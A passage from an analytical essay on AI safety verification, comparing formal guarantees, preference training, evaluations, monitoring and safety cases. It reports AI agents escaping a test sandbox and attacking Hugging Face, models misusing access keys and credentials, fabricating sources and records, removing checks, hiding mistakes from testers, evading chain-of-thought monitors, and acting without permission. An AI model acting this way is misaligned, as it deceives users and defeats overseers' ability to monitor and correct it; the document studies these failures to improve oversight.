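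The proof assumes that the verifier sees only the system's outputs. Anyone who could read the threshold would compare it with 0.05. Even a tester who sees only outputs could separate these two systems by trying the input 0.05, though large networks rarely have such a convenient test. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could exactly check simple properties of a feed-forward network by reading its weights, so Agarwal's claim of independence is wrong. The second theorem limits only testing from outside. The trilemma still holds because it depends only on the first theorem. If no sound and complete verifier is tractable, no verifier has all three properties.

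Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. A fast, sound verifier certified parts covering up to 49% of the square but was inconclusive for parts covering 64% or more. Agarwal takes this to confirm the second theorem. But the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may have broken the requirement somewhere, in which case the verifier was right not to certify it.

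A computer could settle the question exactly in a fraction of a second. The 32 units divide the plane of inputs along at most 32 straight lines into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear within each piece, so its lowest output there is at a corner, and the computer would only need to check the corners.

Testing a system from outside has serious limits, as Nayebi (2026) argues in the refereed paper *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*. When a task has a very large number of possible states, a limited sample will contain too few of the rare states in which the system would do great damage. Nayebi concludes that, under his assumptions, reward hacking, in which a system scores well in ways its designers didn't intend, is "globally inevitable". He recommends concentrating oversight on the states that matter most for safety, which requires knowing roughly which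 states those are.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

A certificate for a fixed system may no longer hold if the system changes its own code. Gumbau Mezquita represents such changes by a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, for certain rules, no procedure can decide whether a program and its successor have the same safety status. He concludes that nobody can certify a system's continued safety until it has stopped changing what it does. In his view, by then the system is no longer general, so only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate.

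The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In Gumbau Mezquita's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ replaces each program with one that answers only when the input is 0. The successor is therefore never safe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe now also knows that its successor won't be. The general question is undecidable only because nobody can always tell whether the present program is safe.

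Other systems never stop changing but always stay safe. Suppose the dam's controller rewrites its forecasting code every night, but a separate program that it can't alter reduces any gate setting above 60% to 60%. The controller might behave differently every day and never break the specification. A system could also adopt a successor only if there is a proof that the successor is safe. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't apply to either system, because it covers only rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

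Gödel's second incompleteness theorem creates a difficulty for self-modifying systems. No consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An AI that relies on such a system can't use it to prove that everything a successor proves with the same rules will be true. The AI can still prove particular facts about the successor's behaviour. For example, it can prove that the gates will stay below 60% if a fixed program enforces that limit.

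Gumbau Mezquita also argues that adding AI supervisors only moves the problem to the supervisors, because a supervisor able to audit a general, self-modifying system must itself be general and self-modifying. But a proof checker is neither, and it doesn't need to understand everything the system might do, as long as someone can supply the proof.

His practical warning is sounder. If a new version starts work before the verifier finishes checking it, it runs for a while without a certificate. Operators can prevent this by making the system wait, but the delay may be costly, and a competitor might not wait.

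### Random-looking records

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, tries to show that even individual actions can be impossible to certify. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million 7s has low complexity because a short program can print it, but the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record would print it.

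Hasan represents each action by a string x that contains the input, the system's output and the policy that the output should follow. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan proves that in any sound formal system there is a limit on n beyond which no one can prove a statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose such a proof existed for n = 1,000,000. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one like this, and then print the x that the proof was about. If the fixed part of this program took 10,000 bits, the whole program would be only about 10,020 bits long, because writing down the number one million takes 20 bits. This contradicts the proof, which showed that no program that short could print x.

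Hasan infers that no formal verifier can certify every compliant action whose complexity is above some fixed limit. This doesn't follow, because an action's compliance may be provable even when its complexity isn't. Suppose a policy caps gate settings at 60%, and an action x contains a setting of 40% and ten million digits of sensor noise. A verifier can certify x by comparing the two percentages, even though nobody can prove how complex the noise is. It can certify every other compliant action under this policy the same way.

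As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output. That is sensible engineering, but Hasan also claims that the formal system can lack a proof that an action is compliant, and in that case there would be no proof to attach.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses a similar argument to claim that some harmful prompts will get past any set of rules for screening them. This proof also concerns an unprovable statement about the length of programs that print a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. A screen that accepts only 50 approved questions is a counterexample. It would be too restrictive for a useful chatbot, but no harmful prompt would get past it. Vassilev may well be right that attackers will keep finding ways around practical rules, but the evidence for that comes from successful attacks rather than Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

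### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Goldwasser and co-authors make a better theoretical case against filters in a refereed paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2026). Großmann reports that they construct language models for which no efficient input filter can distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. They also identify settings in which filtering a model's outputs is computationally intractable.

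Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, describe such constructions as relying on the model having more computing power than the filter, or a secret key that the filter lacks. Suppose a filter has one second to inspect each message, and a user hides a harmful request inside a mathematical puzzle that takes an hour to solve. A model that spends an hour on the puzzle can read the request, but the filter can't. If harmless users send similar puzzles, the filter has to block both kinds or let both through.

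This argument depends on the filter having less computing power than the model, and on cryptographic assumptions of the sort that online banking already relies on. A filter with the same time and information as the model could also solve the puzzle, but it would need about as much computing power. The filter could instead block every message it can't understand in time, which is sound but incomplete, because it would block some harmless messages too. This would matter little for a hotel's booking assistant, since guests don't send it puzzles that take an hour to solve, but much more for a model that helps cryptographers.

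The result therefore supports only the claim that a low-compute filter around a powerful model can't catch everything harmful while allowing everything useful. The paper's title suggests building judgement into the model as the remedy.

### Behaviour that never becomes impossible

Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes harmful answers less likely, but it may not eliminate them. According to Großmann, Wolf and colleagues (2023) show that, within their framework, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model has a nonzero probability of producing.

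For example, suppose a model's behaviour is a mixture of a good character and a bad one, and the bad one has a weight of one in a million. Suppose also that each sentence in a prompt is ten times as likely to appear in the bad character's conversations as in the good one's. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of getting the bad character by ten, so the odds are about even after six sentences and about 100 to 1 after eight. If further training cut the initial weight to one in a trillion, a user would need only six more sentences to reach the same odds.

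This is worrying because even a huge reduction in the starting probability makes the attack only slightly longer. The calculation also suggests how a guarantee might work. If the initial weight were below 10⁻⁵⁰ and no sentence could multiply the odds by more than ten, then a limit of 40 sentences would keep the odds below one in ten billion. But nobody knows how to establish either figure for a real model, or whether real models are mixtures of this kind.

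Dutt and colleagues make a related point about training methods that reweight a model's outputs. Let p(y) be the original probability of an answer y. Training multiplies it by a positive weight w(y), and dividing by a constant Z makes the new probabilities add up to one:

p′(y) = p(y) w(y) / Z

If p(y) is above zero, so is p′(y). The answer never becomes strictly impossible, however small its weight.

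Language models usually give every possible string some tiny probability, but this matters only if a guarantee requires a probability of exactly zero. An answer with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ will almost certainly not appear in a billion billion attempts, which is enough for any sensible high-probability guarantee as long as users can't raise that probability. A developer can also make particular outputs impossible by other means. If the dam's machinery accepts only five commands, anything else the model writes will have no effect on it.

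Dutt and colleagues also tested several kinds of filter on a range of language models. When they allowed the filters more queries, harmful outputs became rarer, but for every model and filter the measured rate levelled off above zero. They identified harmful outputs by keywords, a method that could count a refusal as harmful because it mentions a forbidden subject, or miss a harmful answer in unusual language. The plateau could therefore be partly measurement error, and even a real plateau in these tests wouldn't show that no filter could do better.

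### Whether a small permitted error helps

The preprint *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that guaranteeing safety remains impossible when any small error is permitted. If this were true, high-probability guarantees would be no more achievable than perfect ones.

To show that safety is hard to verify, Yao takes a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and builds a system that acts safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true, and checking this is coNP-complete, which computer scientists believe is about as hard as NP-complete problems. If the formula is ever false, the system fails on at least one of its 2ᵐ possible inputs, so permitting a failure rate below 2⁻ᵐ does not make the check any easier.

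Yao says that a permitted rate of one in a billion falls within this hard region for any sufficiently complex system, but the proof stops applying as systems become more complex. Since 2⁻³⁰ is less than one in a billion, the proof covers that rate only for systems with fewer than 30 bits of input, which is less than four letters of text. Such a system has at most about 540 million possible inputs, and a computer could try them all. For a larger system, the zero-failure bound applies, so about three billion random tests without a failure would support the one-in-a-billion limit with 95% confidence, however complex the system was.

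Yao also makes an argument about how rare safe systems are, claiming that perfectly safe networks have zero volume in the space of all possible weight settings, and that networks with any permitted failure rate therefore have zero volume too. The second step gets the subset relation backwards, because the networks that meet a stricter standard are a subset of those that meet a looser one. If the step were valid, it would also apply to a permitted failure rate of 100%. Every network meets that standard, so all possible networks together would have zero volume.

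Yao's simulation contradicts the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a failure rate below 1%. The first step is also doubtful. Yao assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its weights. If the margin is above the required level, small enough changes to the weights keep it there, so the network is surrounded by other safe ones.

Yao also describes a system with a cryptographic trap that supposedly makes verification take exponentially long. But the trap makes the system behave catastrophically on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would reveal it 99.9% of the time. A trap that worked on only one secret input would be much harder to find, and is a real danger if someone might have tampered with a model.

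### What the theorems leave open

The simplest way around the theorems is to use a sound verifier and accept that it will reject some good systems. Programmers routinely do this with type checkers, which come with many programming languages. A type checker rejects programs that might mix up numbers and text, including some that would have worked, and programmers rewrite those until they pass.

Another option is to restrict the class of systems. Agarwal says exact verification is practical for moderately sized components, such as embedded controllers and classifiers with a limited range of inputs. For larger networks, a fast and sound verifier can cover a limited region of inputs. Agarwal warns that ensuring this region contains the inputs the system will receive in use may be harder than the verification itself.

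Developers can also build a system and its proof together. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* proposes starting from a few models that have the desired property and combining them only through operations that preserve it. For example, if two dam controllers never open the gates more than 60%, then neither does a controller that averages their settings or switches between them. Adding their settings could exceed the limit, because 40% and 50% make 90%. An engineer could combine thousands of controllers by averaging and switching, and the proof would follow from how she built the system.

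The same paper suggests an easier method, in which a judge function, like the gatekeeper at the dam, checks every output and blocks the ones that fail. A judge function for a gate setting can be written in one line, but one for human values would require the specification that nobody has.

Finally, people can accept a statistical bound instead of certainty. The number of random tests required doesn't grow with the system's complexity, so neither Rice's theorem nor NP-hardness rules out such a bound. But the bound doesn't cover an attacker with a secret input or a long prompt.

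## Training and testing without a guarantee

The companies that build today's most capable AI systems mostly do without guarantees. They train a model towards behaviour that people approve of, test it, and monitor it in use. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, they do this because nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter, so developers have to judge it by evaluations and observations in more limited settings.

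### Training towards approval

A language model starts by learning to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
3. The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.

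Direct preference optimisation leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In Constitutional AI, the developer writes principles, and an AI system applies them to produce the training feedback. Großmann points out that all these methods rely on the model to generalise from a limited set of preferences, examples or principles to situations that were not in its training data.

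They also optimise a proxy, the reward model's score, which stands in for what people want. A reward model that agrees with people on nearly every comparison can still be badly wrong about a few answers. Großmann cites two older results on this. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that optimising a proxy reward can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. Gao and colleagues showed in experiments in 2023 that stronger optimisation first improves performance on a more trusted measure, then worsens it.

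The formula for step 3 helps to explain Gao's result. If training worked perfectly, it would reweight the answers as in Dutt and colleagues' formula, with weights that depend on each answer's score, r(y), and the strength of the penalty, β:

p′(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant answers factual questions. Half of its original answers are correct and cite a real source. Nearly all the rest admit that it found nothing, but one in 1,000 is a confident falsehood with a made-up source. The reward model scores these three kinds of answer 1, 0 and 3. The falsehoods score highest because a made-up source can fit the question perfectly. The answers' real values to the user are 1, 0 and −5.

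| Optimisation strength (1/β) | Share of made-up sources | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 85.4% | 2.71 | −4.13 |

A developer who watches only the score sees steady improvement and can't tell that she should stop at a strength of about 1.

Some real failures look much like this. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an unreleased agent that had to name lakes above a certain size and provide a browser citation. It found the right lakes but couldn't provide the citation, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited the upload. Another model used an exposed access key without permission while looking for earnings figures for a Californian county. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made some up and presented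 them as facts from a legitimate source.

### Behaviour that graders can't see

Training can only reward or punish behaviour that a person or program observes. Suppose a coding agent succeeds at a hard task 60% of the time when it works honestly, but can also cheat by altering the tests that check its code. The grader gives 1 for an apparent success, 0 for a failure and −1 for cheating that it catches. If it catches half of all open cheating, the average reward is 0 for cheating and 0.6 for honest work, so training favours honesty. But if the agent learns to hide its cheating and the grader catches only one case in ten, the average reward for cheating rises to 0.8, and training favours hidden cheating.

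This seems to happen in practice. Engadget reports that during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model repeatedly added instructions for its future iterations on how to conceal mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. Großmann also cites 2025 research which found that training a model against a monitor that reads its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) could encourage the model to conceal misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines now recommend that automated graders not see the chain of thought. That removes one reason for a model to disguise its reasoning, but graders then can't reward honest reasoning directly.

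A model can also behave perfectly throughout training and still have learned the wrong goal. Suppose the dam's controller were trained only on dry summers, when the gate settings that keep the river low are always the ones the operator chose the day before. A controller that protects the village and one that repeats yesterday's settings would earn the same reward, but they would behave differently in the first autumn storm. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

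### Evidence that the methods work

Developers can still often repair failures once they know about them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in August 2026 that its AI systems for alignment research had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted.

Mitigating ten out of ten targeted failures is a good record. But even if the targets had been a random sample of failures, the zero-failure bound would still allow the method to be ineffective on about a quarter of failures. The sample wasn't random, because somebody has to know about a failure before choosing it as a target. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily eliminate it. The result supports optimism about known problems but provides little evidence about unknown ones.

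OpenAI's experience with a model built for very long tasks offers evidence both for and against relying on training and testing without a guarantee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of the model revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's training, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The repairs were good enough for OpenAI to continue, but its tests had not found the problems before staff began using the model.

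In a study OpenAI describes, models that did better on an alignment evaluation also tended to do better in real use. Tests can therefore give a developer some evidence about which of two models is better behaved, even if she can't say how often either will misbehave.

### Models that notice the test

Evidence is mixed on how today's models behave when they recognise a test. In an experiment cited by Großmann, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer than it is.

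OpenAI found the opposite in the study of real use. Models that do a lot of "metagaming", or reasoning about what an evaluator wants, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI suggests that what a model thinks the test measures can help explain the gap. For example, a model might ignore a warning that it takes for a puzzle, even though it would have stopped at a real one.

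A developer could correct for the error if she knew that tests made every model look better by the same amount, but not if the error varies in size and direction from one test to another. Such errors may be getting harder to avoid. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The two performed similarly on most alignment evaluations, though the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

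Mowshowitz concludes that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but his conclusion depends on scores looking better when models are aware they are being tested, and OpenAI's study of warnings is a counterexample. It is safer to conclude that a score doesn't mean quite the same thing from one generation of models to the next.

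OpenAI uses two further methods to address the problem. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. When an agent needs tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses. This makes the tests more realistic, but an inconsistent response can still reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

OpenAI also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. An auditor changes the task, watches what the model does, and adjusts its next attempt. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. These audits are good at showing that a failure is possible, but they can't show how often it happens in ordinary use, because the auditor goes looking for it.

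### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious public failure so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents in an environment meant to isolate them. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the following month that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Engadget reports that OpenAI employees have said the agents used an internal software repository as a message board, where they shared the exploits that led to the break-in.

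According to Großmann, METR described this as a "misalignment incident" because the agents recognised that the attack was unintended and took part anyway. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The incident is also misalignment under Christiano's definition, because the agents could tell what their operators wanted and did something else, unlike the system that sold the hotel, which thought its owner would be pleased.

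The incident also undermines the common practice of extrapolating from tests as if agents fail independently. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have joined, and the chance of anything near 700 would have been negligible. Agents that read one another's messages don't fail independently, so a test of 1,200 of them may be closer to one trial than to 1,200. Testing each agent alone would not show what they do together.

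OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm either, so it combines several layers of protection. During training, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring, and gives models no live internet access. As models gain access to more of the world, preventing harm depends more on their alignment.

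How much protection several layers add depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But if one attempt in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all three share, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000, even if each layer does well when tested separately. Capable agents can search for such shared weaknesses. On 20 September 2026, after OpenAI had tightened its defences, a model in training used a flaw in the configuration of the internet's address system to get limited access to the outside world. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

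These precautions take computing power and delay training. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold in August, in part to gather more evidence of alignment.

### A model that failed its tests

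In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

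This is evidence in favour of testing, since the tests found a problem and OpenAI acted on the result at some commercial cost. But OpenAI presumably didn't intend to make a model more deceptive than the last one, and it only discovered after training that it had, which is evidence against relying on training.

OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base. If a developer keeps training new candidates until one passes, that pass is weaker evidence, as it was for the developer with a hundred systems. A developer could hold back some tests and never use them to guide training, much as Seldonian algorithms hold back data, but would have to replace them after a model or two had failed them.

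### Safety cases

Developers increasingly offer a safety case instead of a guarantee. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. The evidence can include a proof or a statistical bound, but it can also consist entirely of tests and expert judgement.

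In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but said a safety case should ideally establish a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Such a bound would be a high-probability guarantee, supported by less conclusive evidence than a mathematical proof.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, is less ambitious. OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations, and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express lists some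 of the details:

- Developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run.
- They should have models attack the sandbox that contains them, to find gaps.
- They should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.
- A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm.

These guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover what happens once people are using the model.

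They also read more like a list of precautions than an argument. A later project provides the outline of an argument. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess. For each claim, the table adds some of the evidence that might support it and one way it might be false.

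| Claim | Possible evidence | How it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions | Training data, graders' records and earlier versions of the model | Graders rewarded hidden cheating without knowing it |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Evaluations and deliberate attacks | The model recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Logs and monitors' alerts | The monitors missed an attempt, or no good opportunity arose |
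| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Tests of how well monitors read the model's reasoning | The model reasons without writing its thoughts down, or writes something misleading |

Nearly everything depends on the claim about detection. If monitors can't detect subversion, then a lack of alerts in tests and internal use is poor evidence that there was none. Let h be the probability, before anyone looks at the logs, that a model has attempted subversion, and d the probability that monitors would have caught it. If there are no alerts, and ignoring false alarms, the probability that it attempted subversion is

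h(1 − d) / (1 − hd)

If h is 10% and d is 95%, a clean record lowers the probability to about 0.6%. If d is 50%, the probability falls only to 5.3%. If d is 10%, it falls only to 9.1%, so the developer would have learned almost nothing from months of clean logs.

Recent evidence on d isn't encouraging. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. He doubts that such monitoring will remain very useful for long where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors able to see both reasoning and actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. A developer can measure d by asking a model to hide something and counting how often the monitor catches it. But the result may not hold when the model decides on its own to hide something, because it may then try harder or less hard.

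Even if all four claims were true, predicting how the model will behave with new users, new tools and more opportunities would still mean extrapolating from its record so far. Nobody yet has a good account of how to justify that extrapolation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it isn't yet possible to write full and correct safety cases for the most advanced systems. The open problems it lists include how to specify the top-level claim, how to measure confidence in an argument, and how far arguments and evaluations generalise.

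Mowshowitz also worries that OpenAI's guidelines rely on a list of risks, since a developer can deal properly with every risk on the list and still be ruined by one that isn't on it. He would also count a model's attempt to do harm as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is direct evidence about the model's motives, and developers should act on it before another attempt succeeds.

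Despite these problems, OpenAI wants arguments of this kind to become an industry standard. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, for the first such level, the evidence would focus on whether people can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. The proposal does not say who would enforce the requirement, which is a large omission because the company that writes the argument also profits from its conclusion.

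### Risk in words

Developers also publish graded judgements of risk. In its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, Anthropic rated the risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for its successor, Opus 5.5. These ratings are somewhat useful, because a company that was only trying to reassure people would probably not have rated its newer model as riskier.

But the grades are of little use to a reader without numbers. If "very low" means one chance in 100,000 and "low" means one in 10,000, the risk has risen tenfold and may still be acceptable. If they mean one in 1,000 and one in 50, it has risen twentyfold and many people would want to stop. It would help to give each grade a numerical range and state the period and kind of harm it covers. Anthropic might fairly reply that any number would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The bridge engineer has the same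 difficulty estimating the chance of a serious mistake in her calculations, but a rough number still helps her see which risk is largest.

### Severe tests

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a stricter standard for this kind of evidence. He draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists should treat claims as conjectures and try to refute them. Under this standard, a safety claim should be given weight only after it has survived severe tests, meaning tests it would probably have failed if it were false. Monitoring a model is a severe test if the monitors would catch 95% of attempts at subversion, but clean logs are weak evidence of safety if the monitors would catch only 10%.

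Navaie argues that safety research differs from most AI research in two ways. Researchers usually try to show that a system can do something, whereas safety researchers claim that it won't do something, even under pressure. Researchers also usually report average performance, whereas safety depends on the worst outcomes. If a model passes 99.9% of a benchmark, he considers the 0.1% it fails more informative, because a safety claim has to rule out those failures.

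Navaie turns this into a code of eight principles, with a scoring scheme for journals, funders and laboratories. In a pilot, he examined ten alignment papers to see how far current work falls short. Nine discussed remaining risks substantively, and four reported worst-case results or results under attack. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. The sample is small, and Navaie classified the papers alone. His 95% confidence interval for the share of papers with independent checks runs from 0 to 27.8%, so such checks could be less rare than the pilot suggests, though they are probably still uncommon.

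The code does not certify any system as safe. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can cover a system whose possible inputs are effectively unlimited, and compares the code to the rules for clinical trials. A trial cannot include every kind of patient, but its rules still make it easier to tell a good treatment from a bad one. Navaie declines to set a numerical target. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but alignment researchers have no comparable record of accidents to calculate such a rate from. He does adopt aviation's principle that evidence should be stronger when the possible harm is worse or harder to undo.

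The standard is sensible and fits OpenAI's recent experience well. OpenAI's alignment tests were severe enough to reject GPT-6.1 Astra, but its earlier tests of the long-running model were too weak to expose failures that appeared only in use. The standard doesn't provide a way to know in advance how severe a test is, because that depends on how a bad model would behave during the test, and a bad model might recognise that it is being tested.

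### The methods compared

| Method | Target | Scope | Main assumptions | Cost in capability | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical bound | Failures that graders can recognise | Cases like the ones in the tests | The system and its users behave the same way in use | Small, unless the system has to abstain | Too many failures show that an assumption was false, or that the tests were lucky |
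| Proof relative to a world model | A written safety specification | Every situation in the model | The model is sound and the specification covers the important harms | High where few useful actions are provably safe | Something is wrong with the model, the specification or the installed software |
| Quantilizer | Limited harm from unusual actions | Decisions with a trusted source of ordinary actions | The ordinary actions are safe and harm is never negative | It loses rare, brilliant ideas | One failure shows little; many show that the source was unsafe |
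| Corrigibility theorem | Deference to a human | In practice, about one round | The system scores its objectives accurately | It waits for approval | The scores were wrong, or the system wasn't maximising them |
| Preference training | Answers that people or written principles favour | None stated | Scores track what people want, including in new situations | Some needless refusals | The proxy or the generalisation was bad, with no indication of which |
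| Evaluations and audits | Failures that testers can think of or find | The test environments | The model doesn't treat tests differently | Delay | One specific fault, and a new test for it |
| Monitoring and containment | Harmful actions, whatever their motive | Activity behind the barriers and visible to monitors | The layers don't share a weakness | More computing power and less access to tools | A gap in the layers, and perhaps a bad motive |
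| Safety case | A claim that the risk is acceptable | One stated use | Every step of the argument holds | Delay, and sometimes a cancelled release | Which step to doubt, if the argument is explicit |

Failures are easier to diagnose when a method comes with a guarantee. If a certified controller floods a village, the engineers have a short written list of assumptions that could have been false. The developer of a trained assistant that lies to a user has to investigate from scratch, and may stop the lying without learning what caused it. A well-written safety case gives a developer some of this advantage without a theorem.

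For the dam's controller, a proof is clearly the better choice. The engineers can write down what they want from it, the gates have few settings, a flood is irreversible, and there is a simple backup. Suppose the controller proposes a gate schedule every six hours, the verifier wrongly rejects one in 20, and each rejection costs £200 in lost electricity. The rejections would cost about £15,000 a year, far less than the damage from flooding a village. Training the controller on people's preferences between gate schedules would add very little, since the operators already know what they prefer.

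By contrast, an assistant that answers a hotel's letters doesn't need a guarantee. Nobody can specify a good reply to a guest who complains about the noise of the sea, so a verifier that passed only provably good replies would pass almost none. Preference training works well for this job. If the assistant writes 15,000 replies a year and one in 500 is bad enough to cost £50 in apologies and refunds, the owner loses £1,500 a year but saves far more than that in wages.

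She does need a guarantee for the contracts. A few lines of ordinary software could stop the assistant from signing anything worth more than £1,000 without her approval, and an engineer could verify those lines as easily as the limit on the gates. For most general assistants, it seems right to train and test the behaviour that nobody can specify, and to guarantee a narrow limit on the actions that can't be undone. The limit won't catch everything, because the assistant might still promise a guest free board for life in a letter, and a court might hold her to it.

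That arrangement is much less safe when an agent can attack the software that enforces the limit. The hotel's assistant has no reason to look for flaws in the contract system and probably couldn't exploit one, but OpenAI's agents looked for flaws and found them in barriers that professional engineers had built. The developer of such agents can't treat the limit as fixed while testing everything else. Cutting off live internet access during training makes a model less useful to researchers, but it is the more sensible choice until somebody can show that the monitors would catch the next attempt.

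## Does alignment mean anything without a guarantee?

Developers who train and test their models without a guarantee still call them aligned, and some critics think the word means very little. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) call it a "rhetorical placeholder" for a relationship between people and machines that few people oppose in principle but that has no shared definition.

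The idea of an empty signifier comes from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. It is a term without a fixed meaning, which different groups fill with meanings of their own. Its vagueness is useful because people who want different things can unite behind the same word. A party that campaigns for "change" can attract both people who want higher taxes and people who want lower ones, until it has to commit to a tax policy.

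Nobody can train a model on "human values" in the abstract. The training data comes from people who rate the model's answers, and somebody has to write their instructions. Kirk and colleagues classify these instructions by what raters judge and who defines the terms. Raters can judge a broad dimension, such as which answer is better, or a specific one, such as which is more honest. The definitions can be prescriptive, with detailed guidelines that every rater must follow, or descriptive, with each rater deciding what the words mean.

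| | Prescriptive definitions | Descriptive definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Broad dimensions | Raters choose the best summary of a text after reading a detailed account of what makes a summary good | Visitors to a website say which of two models gave the better answer |
| Specific dimensions | Raters judge whether answers are safe, using objectives derived from Google's AI principles | Crowdworkers judge which answer is more helpful or harmless, and interpret those words as they see fit |

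The vaguest case they found was a study that asked raters how much an edit improved an answer's "alignment with human values". The study didn't define the phrase or name any dimensions of it, so the raters had to supply the meaning that the researchers wanted to measure.

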